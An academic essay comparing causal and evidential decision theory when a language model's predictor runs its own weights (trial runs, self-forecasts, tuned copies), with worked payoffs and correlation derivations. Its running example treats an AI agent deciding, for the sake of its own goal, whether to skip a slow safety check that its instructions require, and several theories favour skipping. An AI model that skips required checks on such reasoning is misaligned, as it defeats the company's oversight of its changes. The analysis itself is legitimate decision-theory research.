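# Causal decision theory when the predictor is a copy of the agent

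## What is an action node, and what counts as a copy?

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should take the act whose effects are best in expectation and ignore anything the act is merely evidence for. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), that evidence counts too, so the agent should take the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act. The two theories lead to the same act in most everyday decisions, but they lead to different acts when someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set the rewards based on that prediction.

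Philosophers worked out both theories with human choosers in mind. For a language model, the predictor can be the model itself, which no human has had to deal with. Before release, a developer can run the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on a trial task, or train a duplicate of the model to forecast it, and then decide what the released model may do. As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's weights.

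Causal decision theorists often draw a decision as a diagram in which the agent's choice has no causes, and they treat the choice as probabilistically independent of any prediction already made. Assuming independence may be reasonable when the predictor is a stranger relying on a questionnaire, but it is less clearly reasonable when the predictor and the agent run on the same weights.

### Newcomb's problem

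The standard case for separating the theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

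| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weighs each row by how likely the forecasts are *given* that choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, does the sums for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
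- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These figures strongly favor taking one box. CDT, however, uses the same probability for the forecast in both rows, because the choice cannot affect a forecast that already exists. If *p* is the agent's probability that the predictor foresaw one box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so decision theorists call it the dominant act.

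The theories can conflict even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Neal puts the threshold at an accuracy of 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. The low threshold matters for AI systems because their forecasts of each other may be useful but far from perfect.

### Observing a choice and setting it

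The disagreement is easier to state with causal graphs. In a causal graph, an arrow from variable X to variable Y means that X directly influences Y, and X is called a parent of Y. A variable with arrows into two others is their common cause, and it can make them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Each happens with probability 0.9 on days with the deficiency and 0.1 on other days. She cannot tell whether she has the deficiency. Bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20.

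Somebody who *observes* that Cheryl has eaten a banana learns something about her potassium level, and so about her risk of a migraine. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't. EDT, at least in its simplest form, uses these probabilities to calculate expected values, which are about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. According to EDT, then, Cheryl should not eat the banana.

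To *intervene* on a variable, by contrast, is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the graph, this means deleting every arrow into the variable and leaving the rest unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(A = a) and an observation as A = a. If an intervention determines whether Cheryl eats a banana, her eating it is no evidence about her potassium, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Eating is now worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2. In this form of CDT, the agent treats its own act as an intervention, so Cheryl eats the banana.

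Estimating the two quantities also requires different data. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent can estimate the observational quantity by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording what they chose and what they got. To estimate the interventional quantity, somebody would have to assign the acts at random, and in a Newcomb case they would have to do it in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

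### The action node

Write A for the agent's act, F for the forecast and U for the payoff. The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem is then very small:

A → U ← F

The act and the forecast both influence the payoff, and nothing connects them to each other. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, draws this graph with the act as a square and calls the square an action node. It has no parents. Spohn's reason is that an agent in the middle of deciding has no use for probabilities about what it will decide, and without such probabilities the model has nothing with which to tie the act to earlier causes. Pearl reaches the same picture from the other side, by starting with an outside observer's graph, in which the act has ordinary causes, and cutting the arrows into it once the observer becomes the one who acts. (Spohn himself sets up the small graph as the orthodox view and goes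 on to argue for a different one.)

The independence assumption can be written in one line:

P(F = f | do(A = a)) = P(F = f)

Setting the act to *a* does not change the probability of any forecast. Anna Salamon's 2009 essay *Decision theory* explains that anyone building a machine that reasons this way must give it a probability distribution over the forecast that does not vary with the machine's choice. The machine must treat its act as uncorrelated with everything except the act's effects, however good the predictor's record.

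But there is a weaker and a stronger claim here. Consider a second graph, with a common cause C behind both the act and the forecast:

A ← C → F, together with A → U ← F

The common cause C might be the agent's character, or what MacDermott and colleagues call its predisposition. Hardly anyone denies that some such thing exists. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the common cause a "noncontentious elaboration" of the story, and Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes it in a formal model. In that model, the agent's decision theory and background traits such as age and education influence both the act and the forecast. There is no arrow from act to forecast, because the forecast comes first, and none from forecast to act, because the agent does not know the forecast.

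The one-line formula also holds in the second graph, because intervening on A deletes the arrow from C to A and leaves F unchanged. The *observational* version, P(F = f | A = a) = P(F = f), fails there, since an observer who sees the act learns about C and, through C, about the forecast. In the small graph, where A has no parents, both versions hold, and EDT and CDT recommend the same act. So a causal decision theorist who draws the small graph assumes both that choices do not alter past forecasts and that an agent deciding what to do may leave C out or cut it off from its own choice. Philosophers defend the second assumption by appealing to what a deliberating agent can know about itself. Copies pose a problem for this defence because C is then a file of weights that the predictor may be running, rather than a vague matter of character.

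### A forecast that sets permissions

Boxes of money don't suit software well, so this example is closer to practice. A company deploys an AI agent whose instructions include a slow check before certain changes to a system. Before deployment, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will carry out the check. If the predictor forecasts "check", the company grants the agent wider permissions, which are worth 10 to the agent's goal, whatever that goal is. If it forecasts "skip", the company grants the ordinary permissions, worth 0. Skipping the check saves time worth 1. The company sets the permissions before the agent chooses, and nothing the agent does on this task will change them.

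| | Forecast: check | Forecast: skip |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the check | 10 | 0 |
| Skip it | 11 | 1 |

In either column, skipping is better than checking by 1. If *p* is the agent's probability that the forecast was "check", checking has an expected value of 10*p* and skipping has 10*p* + 1. An agent that follows CDT and accepts the independence assumption therefore skips.

Suppose the company deploys 200 such agents on separate tasks, 100 of which check and 100 of which skip, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group. Among the agents that check, 90 have wide permissions and collect 10 each, while the other 10 collect nothing, for an average of 9. Among those that skip, 10 were wrongly predicted to check and collect 11 each, while the other 90 collect 1 each, for an average of 2. Each agent that skips collects 1 more than it would have by checking with the same permissions.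 The agents that check still average far more, because most of them were predicted to check and so started with wide permissions.

For EDT, what matters is the gap between two conditional probabilities, the choice-prediction correlation:

ρ = P(F = check | A = check) − P(F = check | A = skip)

Checking has the higher expected value given the act when 10ρ is greater than 1, that is, when ρ exceeds 0.1. In the group of 200 it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A predictor equally accurate about both acts passes the threshold once it is right more than 55% of the time. (In Newcomb's problem the corresponding value of ρ is 0.001, since only $1,000 stands against $1,000,000.)

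The same ratio, 1 to 10, also matters when a developer is choosing which decision theory the agents should have. Sjölander compares theories by imagining that a policy-maker sets the theory for a whole population. Suppose that CDT makes everyone take the dominant act and EDT makes everyone take the other. Then CDT yields more on average only if switching the population from one theory to the other changes the probability of an unfavourable forecast by less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is again 0.1 for the slow check. But the quantity compared with this ratio is now the causal effect of the agent's decision theory on the forecast, whereas ρ may reflect mere correlation with the act. A predictor that went only by an agent's manufacturer could have a high ρ, but its forecasts would not change if someone changed how the agent makes decisions.

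### Trial runs, self-forecasts, tuned copies and outside models

Early philosophical work on copies described them as twins, two prisoners who think exactly alike. Each must choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and soon after them David Lewis, observed that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's choice in place of the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues give the modern version, in which the opponent has identical source code. For real language models, "identical" must be defined carefully, because the same weights can produce different actions.

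At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then usually draws one token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a different draw can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of action. An agent's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action, given its weights and its input. Two runs with the same weights and input have the same policy, but their draws can differ unless someone also fixes the state of the random number generator and the numerical conditions of the computation.

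Even that is hard to arrange on a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes tests on thousands of completions from OpenAI's models with the random seed fixed. The outputs still diverged at a small number of positions in the text because of rounding. Computers get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on factors such as how many requests a server is handling at once.

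The predictor in the slow-check example could be any of four things. The graph A → U ← F would be the same for all four, but they differ a good deal in what they share with the agent.

| Predictor | Weights | Input | What links the forecast to the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | The agent's | The task itself | The same policy produces both |
| Self-forecast | The agent's | A question about the task | Whatever the model can report about its own behaviour |
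| Tuned copy | The agent's, altered by further training | A question about the task | Shared origin, plus a record of the agent's behaviour |
| Outside model | Its own | A question about the task | A record of the agent's behaviour |

In a **trial run**, the company runs the agent's weights on the same task the agent will face and uses the result as its forecast. If the run includes the check, the forecast is "check". Because the weights and input are the same, the policy is too, so the forecast and the later choice can differ only because of sampling draws or rounding. An earlier run of the agent on an identical task also counts as a trial run. But "the same input" is a hard condition to meet for an agent that uses tools. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, the set of available tools and live databases among the things that can change the model's input even when the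 user's visible request is identical.

A **self-forecast** uses the same weights on a different input. The company describes the task and asks the model whether it would carry out the check. The probabilities behind the answer are the model's policy for *that question*, which need not match its policy for the task. The two might match if the model answers by internally working out what it would do and reporting the result. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes this mechanism as a hypothesis and calls it self-simulation. They might also match only loosely, because the model is describing AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) showed models the exact test items and asked how they would behave, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Answers to the general question predicted a model's behaviour about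 as well as answers to the personal one. So a forecast made with the same weights may not draw on anything specific to those weights.

A **tuned copy** starts with the agent's weights and is then fine-tuned on records of the agent's behaviour to improve its answers to the forecasting question, which changes the weights. Binder and colleagues found that a model they had trained to predict itself no longer behaved quite like the original, and they used the trained model's behaviour as the prediction target. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem, and describe the tuned model's reports as partly about the model before tuning. It therefore matters which model the company deploys. If it deploys the original and keeps the tuned copy as a forecaster, the agent and predictor are similar but have slightly different policies. If it deploys the tuned model, the training records describe the original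 model's behaviour rather than the deployed agent's.

An **outside model** has entirely separate weights from the agent and learns about it from its past outputs. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and compared its forecasts with those of the Llama model trained on the same facts about itself. The questions were simple, such as whether Llama's answer to a given prompt would be an even number, and the researchers checked the forecasts by running Llama on the prompt. In this report, a copy is a system that shares the agent's weights or comes from them by training, so an outside model is not a copy. It is the nearest thing in machine learning to Newcomb's original predictor, who studies a chooser from the outside. The agent's policy is still a common cause of the prediction and the choice, because it produced the outputs the outside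 model learned from and will also produce the choice. But the outside model learned from a finite set of examples, and it has to guess any part of the policy that they did not reveal.

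## Why would a causal decision theorist treat the choice as independent of the prediction?

Causal decision theorists need to defend the step where an agent sets aside the common cause of its choice and the prediction, and treats its choice as no evidence about the prediction. Philosophers wrote most defences of this step with people in mind, and some of those defences fit language models badly.

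### Choices as interventions

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Clark Glymour and Chris Meek argued that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced. On their view, both sides can use EDT's formula, which weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, but they disagree about what to count as "the act". An agent can condition on an event E, such as its skipping the slow check, or on a further event I, an action that brings E about. If the agent conditions on I, and I is an intervention, EDT's formula gives the same advice as CDT.

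To see why, add an intervention variable to the graph in which C is the common cause of the act A and the forecast F:

I → A ← C → F

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, the philosopher Reuben Stern represents the agent's intervention as a variable I, which has no causes in the graph and can set the act A to any value. By an axiom of causal modelling called the Causal Markov Condition, two variables must be probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or both are causes of something whose value is already known. None of these exceptions applies to I and the forecast F. Their only connection runs through A, where two arrows collide, and a deliberating agent doesn't yet know A. Intervening to skip is therefore no evidence about the forecast, and skipping scores 1 higher even under EDT's formula.

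Cutting the arrows into the act, as Pearl does in his book *Causality*, gives the same probabilities. As Spohn explains the procedure, an outside observer's probability for a whole course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on that variable's parents. Leaving out the payoff, the product for the slow check is:

P(c, a, f) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(f | c)

An agent who sets the act deletes the middle factor:

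P(c, f | do(A = a)) = P(c) × P(f | c)

Adding this up over the values of C gives P(f), which does not depend on *a*. Christopher Hitchcock took up the graphical approach again in 2016. According to Stern, Hitchcock defends a "causal decision metatheory", on which people facing a decision problem should use causal models to state their causal assumptions and the question they are asking.

Anna Salamon's essay *Decision theory* reaches the same conclusion about machines. She told a reader that one could add the act's parents to the graph, but the decision procedure would not use them. The agent would still have to "view its action as uncorrelated with Omega's belief about its action", where Omega is the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

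Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, concedes that it can be unreasonable for an agent in Newcomb's problem to believe that it is intervening. An intervention would be uncorrelated with the prediction, but the agent knows that the predictor is reliable and has no reason to think itself an exception. Stern replies on the interventionist's behalf that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should plan for the case in which it is intervening, even if it is confident that it isn't. This is consistent, but an agent that knows a company has already run its weights on the same task would be planning for a situation that it has excellent evidence it is not in.

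Stern also finds that treating choices as interventions doesn't always lead to CDT's advice. Suppose a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low weight, and so can a genetic condition that is worse for the baby. Because she already knows the baby will be underweight, intervening to smoke lowers the probability she assigns to the genetic condition, although smoking can't alter the baby's genes. EDT's formula then gives her a reason to smoke, which no causal decision theorist wants to endorse.

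Another difficulty is that when an agent is unsure which causal hypothesis is true, its act and the prediction can be correlated in its beliefs even if they are independent under every hypothesis it considers. To prevent this, Stern proposes two stricter conditions on what counts as a genuine choice. Chance Indifference requires every option to have the same objective chance just before the agent decides. Chance Transparency, which is weaker, requires the agent to be certain what those chances are. Under either condition, all the hypotheses the agent considers give the act the same chance, so the act is not evidence for one hypothesis over another.

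These conditions are unusually concrete for language models, because a model's policy is a set of probabilities for actions. If those are the relevant chances, a model that carries out the check 90% of the time fails Chance Indifference and has no genuine choice about checking. To satisfy Chance Transparency, it would need to be certain that the chance is 90%. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of themselves did about as well as their forecasts for AI agents in general, which gives little reason to expect such certainty.

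### Where the intervention would come from

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that interventions of the required kind may not exist. In causal modelling, an intervention is a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes, and having a real choice between two acts doesn't guarantee that there is such a cause. The word "intervene" makes this easy to miss, because an agent with a real choice seems able to intervene to bring about either act.

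Schwarz considers two reasons a predictor in Newcomb's problem might make mistakes. The agent's disposition C might not completely determine its choice, or C might determine the choice but the predictor might detect C imperfectly. In the second case, nothing outside C influences the act, so no intervention is possible, but the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots have a freedom that escapes causation, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents.

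A language model at temperature zero comes very close to this case. Temperature controls how strongly the decoder favours the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the decoder always takes the top one. Apart from rounding differences, the weights and the input (together, C) then determine every token the model writes, including the ones that carry out the check or skip it, so nothing corresponds to I. If the forecast comes from a trial run on the same input, the forecast and the act agree every time, and the choice-prediction correlation ρ is 1.

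An agent can't infer from a predictor's mistakes that its own choice is an intervention. Suppose an outside model predicts the same temperature-zero agent and is right only 70% of the time. The model's errors arise between C and F, because it has learned the agent's policy imperfectly, and they don't affect the path from C to A. An engineer could intervene by overwriting the agent's output with "skip", but that would be an action by the engineer rather than by the agent.

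Schwarz's next objection applies to agents whose acts do have some independent cause. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles, for example, might sometimes make the person take one box. These fluctuations would be independent of the person's character, so they would count as interventions in the technical sense. But it would be wrong to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if a fluctuation produced it, because the person doesn't control the fluctuations, and they needn't respond to anything the person believes or wants.

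Sampling gives a language model noise of this kind. Suppose for simplicity that the whole decision depends on one draw, and that the model's policy is to check either 90% or 10% of the time. The decoder draws a number *u* at random between 0 and 1, and the model checks if *u* is below its probability of checking.

| Draw | Policy: check 90% | Policy: check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| *u* below 0.1 | Check | Check |
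| *u* from 0.1 to 0.9 | Check | Skip |
| *u* above 0.9 | Skip | Skip |

When *u* is below 0.1 or above 0.9, the draw determines the act whatever the model's policy is. The act is then no evidence about the policy, or about a forecast made in a separate run with its own draw. So a fifth of the draws set the act independently of the policy, as an intervention is supposed to. In the other four fifths, the act depends on the policy, which also influenced the forecast.

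The agent can't choose the draws that break the correlation between its act and the prediction. The model's computation produces the probabilities, and a random number generator picks *u*. If the agent evaluates skipping as an intervention, it is in effect considering what would happen if *u* came out above 0.9, which it can't bring about. Its reasons for and against skipping can affect the act only through the probabilities, which come from the same weights that the predictor used.

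Comparing sampling noise to a muscle twitch is slightly unfair for models that write out their reasoning before they act. Such a model samples every token of its reasoning, and an early draw can lead it to considerations that end in a decision to skip. The noise then affects the choice through deliberation, and everything the model writes after the draw can still respond to its goals. This weakens the complaint that the noise is insensitive to the agent's goals. But the agent still doesn't choose the draw, so the complaint about control still applies.

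An interventionist can avoid this problem by no longer treating interventions as events that might really occur. Stern notes that P(F | do(A)) only looks like a conditional probability. It is the probability of the forecast under a special kind of supposition, and an agent can suppose that its act had no prior causes even if the act certainly has them. But this gives up the appeal of Glymour and Meek's proposal, which was that one formula would serve both camps once they agreed on the causal facts. The causal decision theorist then needs a separate argument that agents should deliberate under this supposition.

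### Agents unsure whether they can intervene

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, agrees that some agents can't intervene, and thinks that EDT gives them the right advice. One example is a Newcomb predictor that is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent doesn't control the air pressure, so it has no reason to think it can make itself an exception. It should expect $950,000 from taking one box and $51,000 from taking both.

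Many agents won't know enough about the source of the errors to tell whether they are intervening. A simple rule would be to average the two theories. If *c* is the agent's confidence that it is intervening, the value of an act is *c* times its value under CDT plus (1 − *c*) times its value under EDT. In Newcomb's problem with the 95% predictor, an agent following this rule takes both boxes only if *c* is above 899/900.

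The slow check has a lower threshold because the stakes are less lopsided. With a forecaster that is right 90% of the time about both acts, checking beats skipping by 7 under EDT (9 against 2), and skipping beats checking by 1 under CDT. If *c* is the agent's credence that its choice is an intervention, the averaging rule favors skipping when *c* × 1 is greater than (1 − *c*) × 7, or when *c* is above 7/8.

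Stern rejects simple averaging because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows that it has no influence on her plans for Halloween. She is less sure whether her plan comes from an obsession with Halloween, which makes children colour their skin and also gets them ostracised at school. Under the averaging rule, any doubt about whether she is intervening brings in every correlation with yellowish skin, so Moriah would wrongly count the risk of fatigue against her costume, even though she knows that her intention has nothing to do with her iron levels.

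Stern's own rule applies to the intention to act. Let K range over causal hypotheses, each of which specifies what causes what and with what probabilities, and let *i*ₐ be the forming of an intention to do *a*. Then:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(*i*ₐ, K)

where V is the value the agent expects if it forms that intention and K is true. Under some hypotheses the intention has no causes in the graph, and the agent then reasons as CDT advises. Under others a common cause produces the intention, and the agent takes account of what the intention reveals about that cause. Moriah therefore worries about being ostracised but not about fatigue.

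Stern's rule can also be applied to software. Suppose that the slow check sometimes fails because a tool times out, and that the same faulty tool made the trial run fail. The resulting correlation between act and forecast does not count under Stern's rule, because it doesn't depend on what the agent intends. A correlation due to shared weights does count, because the weights produce the intention. An agent that is sure of this, and knows that its forecaster ran the same weights, gets the same advice from Stern's rule as from EDT and carries out the check.

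Few causal decision theorists will accept Stern's rule in full. In one example, smoking is harmless and correlates with lung cancer only because a gene promotes both. Most philosophers, including many who otherwise favour EDT, think that someone in this situation who enjoys smoking should smoke. But under Stern's rule, a person who suspects that the gene may be influencing their intention has some reason to abstain. Stern accepts this result, arguing that choosing to smoke in such a case does raise the probability of cancer.

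### Probabilities for one's own acts

Spohn offers a different defence, based on what a deliberating agent can believe. He does not let the agent assign probabilities to its own acts, so he gives the act no parents in the causal graph. The Markov condition then makes the act probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't cause, and he regards this step from causal to probabilistic independence as characteristic of CDT. He admits that he has not really argued for the ban on act probabilities or for the parentless act, and that both are more or less what he finds in most of the literature.

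Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is deciding between. Suppose an agent prefers skipping the check to carrying it out, and is offered a bet that pays 1 if it skips. The agent can buy the bet and then skip, which makes a profit at any price below 1, so its fair price for the bet is 1. If fair prices measure degrees of belief, the agent is already certain that it will skip. Carrying out the check is then no longer a serious possibility for it, and a theory of choice has no options left to rule out. Levi doesn't say that an agent with such probabilities would be incoherent, only that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in its deliberation.

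In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz critically examined this argument. As Levi reports the objection, an agent's willingness to buy the bet *and* skip doesn't reveal what it would pay for the bet alone. Levi answers that when the bet is considered alone, the agent isn't deciding whether to skip, and he doesn't object to self-prediction in that situation.

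Levi's argument also requires that the agent fully believe it will do whatever it chooses. This is a reasonable idealisation for a person deciding whether to take a second box, but it is doubtful for a sampled model that knows how its decoder works. Such a model could strongly favour skipping the check and still produce it one time in ten. It should then pay less than 1 for the bet, so its confidence stops short of certainty.

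In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that agents may assign probabilities to their own options. Someone choosing a wine is uncertain which they will pick, and probability is the best available theory of uncertainty. They can also judge that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink petrol. If these probabilities had to disappear when deliberation began and return when it ended, they would change without any new evidence, contrary to the usual rules for updating beliefs.

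In one of Hájek's cases, an agent studies someone's options, goals and habits, forms probabilities for what that person will do, and then discovers that the person is itself. On Levi's view, the agent would then have to give up those probabilities, even though it has only gained information. Someone could easily put a language model in the same position by asking it to predict an unnamed system's behavior from its logs and then revealing that the logs are the model's own.

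For copies, Hájek's most damaging example is a twin. If I believe that my twin will choose whatever I choose, and I may not have a probability for my own choice, then I may not have one for the twin's choice either. Hájek adds that the problem remains if the two choices are merely correlated. The slow check shows how. With a forecaster that is right 90% of the time about both acts, the laws of probability require:

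P(F = check) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(A = check)

An agent that is 50% confident that the forecast was "check" must also assign a 50% probability to checking. If the ban forbids assigning a probability to checking, it also forbids assigning one to the forecast, which is the *p* that CDT uses to calculate expected values. This doesn't matter in the slow check, because skipping is better by 1 whatever *p* is. But in a problem where neither act dominates, the agent could not calculate which act has the higher expected value. It could avoid this problem by treating its act as uncorrelated with the forecast, but the ban was meant to support that assumption.

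One reason to ban agents from assigning probabilities to their own acts during deliberation is that "I will probably do it, so I should do it" is bad reasoning. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that agrees the reasoning is bad but denies that a ban is needed to avoid it. An act's expected value depends on how likely the outcomes are given the act, or supposing it, not on how likely the act itself is.

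The same observation shows that the ban on act probabilities doesn't by itself establish independence. An agent that has no probability for checking can still hold that the forecast "check" has probability 0.9 given that it checks and 0.1 given that it skips. These are the only probabilities EDT needs. Spohn's small graph excludes them because it has no arrow from act to forecast, and every dependence in the agent's model must follow a causal arrow. To establish independence, the ban needs a further premise, that only causal dependence should count in a decision.

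### Skipping the check without the independence assumption

That premise is the oldest argument for CDT, and it has a lot of intuitive appeal. Suppose a gene explains the link between smoking and cancer. Smokers can't change their genes, and they would rather smoke whichever genes they have. Likewise, skipping the slow check is better whichever permissions the company has set.

Nothing in this argument requires the agent to deny that its act is evidence. It can believe that agents who skip were probably forecast to skip, and hold that the fact is irrelevant to what it should do. A form of CDT due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms is built in this way. It uses *dependency hypotheses*, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend on its present act. Writing K for such a hypothesis and *o* for an outcome:

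U(a) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(o | a, K) × V(o) ]

The inner sum is EDT's formula, applied separately within each hypothesis. The outer sum weights each result by P(K), the agent's current confidence in that hypothesis, which is the same for every act. EDT would use P(K | a) instead.

The slow check example has two hypotheses. Under K₁ the permissions are wide, so checking yields 10 and skipping yields 11. Under K₂ the permissions are ordinary, so checking yields 0 and skipping yields 1. Suppose the agent is 50% confident in each hypothesis and believes the forecaster is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses.

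| | Lewis and Skyrms | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the check | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Skip it | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |

Both columns describe an agent with the same beliefs, including a correlation of 0.8 between choice and prediction. The agent on the left does not update its weights on the act it is considering, but it does not assume that P(F | A) equals P(F) either. By the same calculation, the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz concludes that decision theory does not need interventions.

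Schwarz later qualified this in *IDT again*, reporting that Stern had convinced him that orthodox causal models can't easily serve as dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis would give probability 1 to the opaque box being full. A variable whose value is certain no longer varies with its causes, and this breaks another standard rule of causal modelling, that a graph may not contain arrows that make no difference to the probabilities. If a single orthodox model is used for the whole problem instead, conditioning on the ordinary act brings the correlation back. These are problems for writing dependency hypotheses as causal graphs. Lewis's version doesn't need graphs, since K₁ can be the statement that checking would yield 10 and skipping would yield 11.

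That statement is harder to interpret when the forecast is perfect. At temperature zero, with an exact trial run, the agent assigns zero probability to skipping the check after a "check" forecast. The probability of an outcome given K₁ and skipping is then undefined under the usual definition, which would divide by zero. The causal decision theorist has to use the payoff table's figure of 11 as what skipping *would* yield, even though the agent believes this case can't happen. This commits the theorist to a way of reasoning about hypotheticals, but not to the claim that the act and the forecast are independent.

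CDT can do without the assumption that the choice is independent of the prediction. The assumption also doesn't favour CDT over EDT, since the two theories agree about any agent that sincerely believes it. Spohn even combines CDT with one-boxing, by placing the decision before the prediction. A measured ρ close to 1 between a model and its trial run shows that the model would be wrong to believe the two are independent. But a model that follows Lewis and Skyrms can accept that result and still skip the check.

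## How strongly does a shared model tie the choice to the prediction?

The best act in the slow check depends on ρ, the correlation between the agent's choice and the prediction, if the agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT), but not if it follows the causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms. When the predictor runs the agent's own weights, ρ depends mostly on how much the agent already knows about its own policy.

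### Two draws from one policy

Let *q* be the probability, under the model's policy, of carrying out the check on a particular task. When the forecast F comes from a single trial run, F and the agent's later act A are both draws from this policy, and the sampling in one run doesn't affect the sampling in the other.

The two runs are like two tosses of a bent coin. One toss is evidence about the other only for someone who doesn't know the coin's exact bias, because a head then makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. Similarly, F and A are independent given *q*, but correlated for an agent that is unsure of *q*.

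Let *m* be the mean of *q* under the agent's beliefs, and Var(*q*) its variance, which measures how unsure the agent is. The agent then expects to check with probability *m*. The probability that both runs check is the average of *q*², which equals *m*² + Var(*q*). Dividing by *m* gives:

P(F = check | A = check) = m + Var(q) / m

The probability that the trial run checks and the agent skips is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *m* − *m*² − Var(*q*). Dividing by 1 − *m* gives:

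P(F = check | A = skip) = m − Var(q) / (1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(q) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the variance of the act, where a check counts as 1 and a skip as 0. So ρ is the share of the agent's uncertainty about its act that comes from not knowing its policy. The rest comes from the agent's own sampling draw, which has no bearing on the forecast.

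| Agent's beliefs about *q* | *m* | Var(*q*) | ρ | EDT value of checking | EDT value of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.95 or 0.05, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 9.05 | 1.95 |
| 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If an agent knows that it checks with probability *q* = 0.7, its trial run matches its act 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Its act is still no evidence about the forecast, which is "check" with probability 0.7 whichever act it takes, so EDT agrees with CDT that it should skip. If the agent instead thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, checking is strong evidence that *q* is 0.95, and so that the trial run checked too. If *q* must be either 0 or 1, as it is for a model at temperature zero, the act reveals the forecast completely.

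An agent needs only a little uncertainty about its own behaviour to pass the thresholds given earlier, above which EDT favours the check (0.1) or, in Newcomb's problem, taking one box (0.001). With *m* at 0.5, an agent reaches the threshold for the slow check if it can't tell whether it checks 34% or 66% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, it reaches the threshold if it can't tell whether it takes one box 48.4% or 51.6% of the time.

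ρ can be large even when the agent is confident about its act. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it will check. If this is because it assigns 99% probability to its policy always checking and 1% to its policy never checking, ρ is 1. If it instead knows that its policy checks 99% of the time, ρ is 0.

An agent could lower ρ by reading the results of earlier runs of the same weights on the same task, not including the run that produced the forecast. Suppose it first treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes ρ 1/3. After it reads the results of *n* runs, ρ falls to 1/(*n* + 3), regardless of how many were checks and how many were skips. After six runs ρ is 1/9, and EDT still recommends the check. After eight runs it is 1/11, and EDT recommends skipping. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would need to read the results of 998 runs before EDT recommended taking both boxes.

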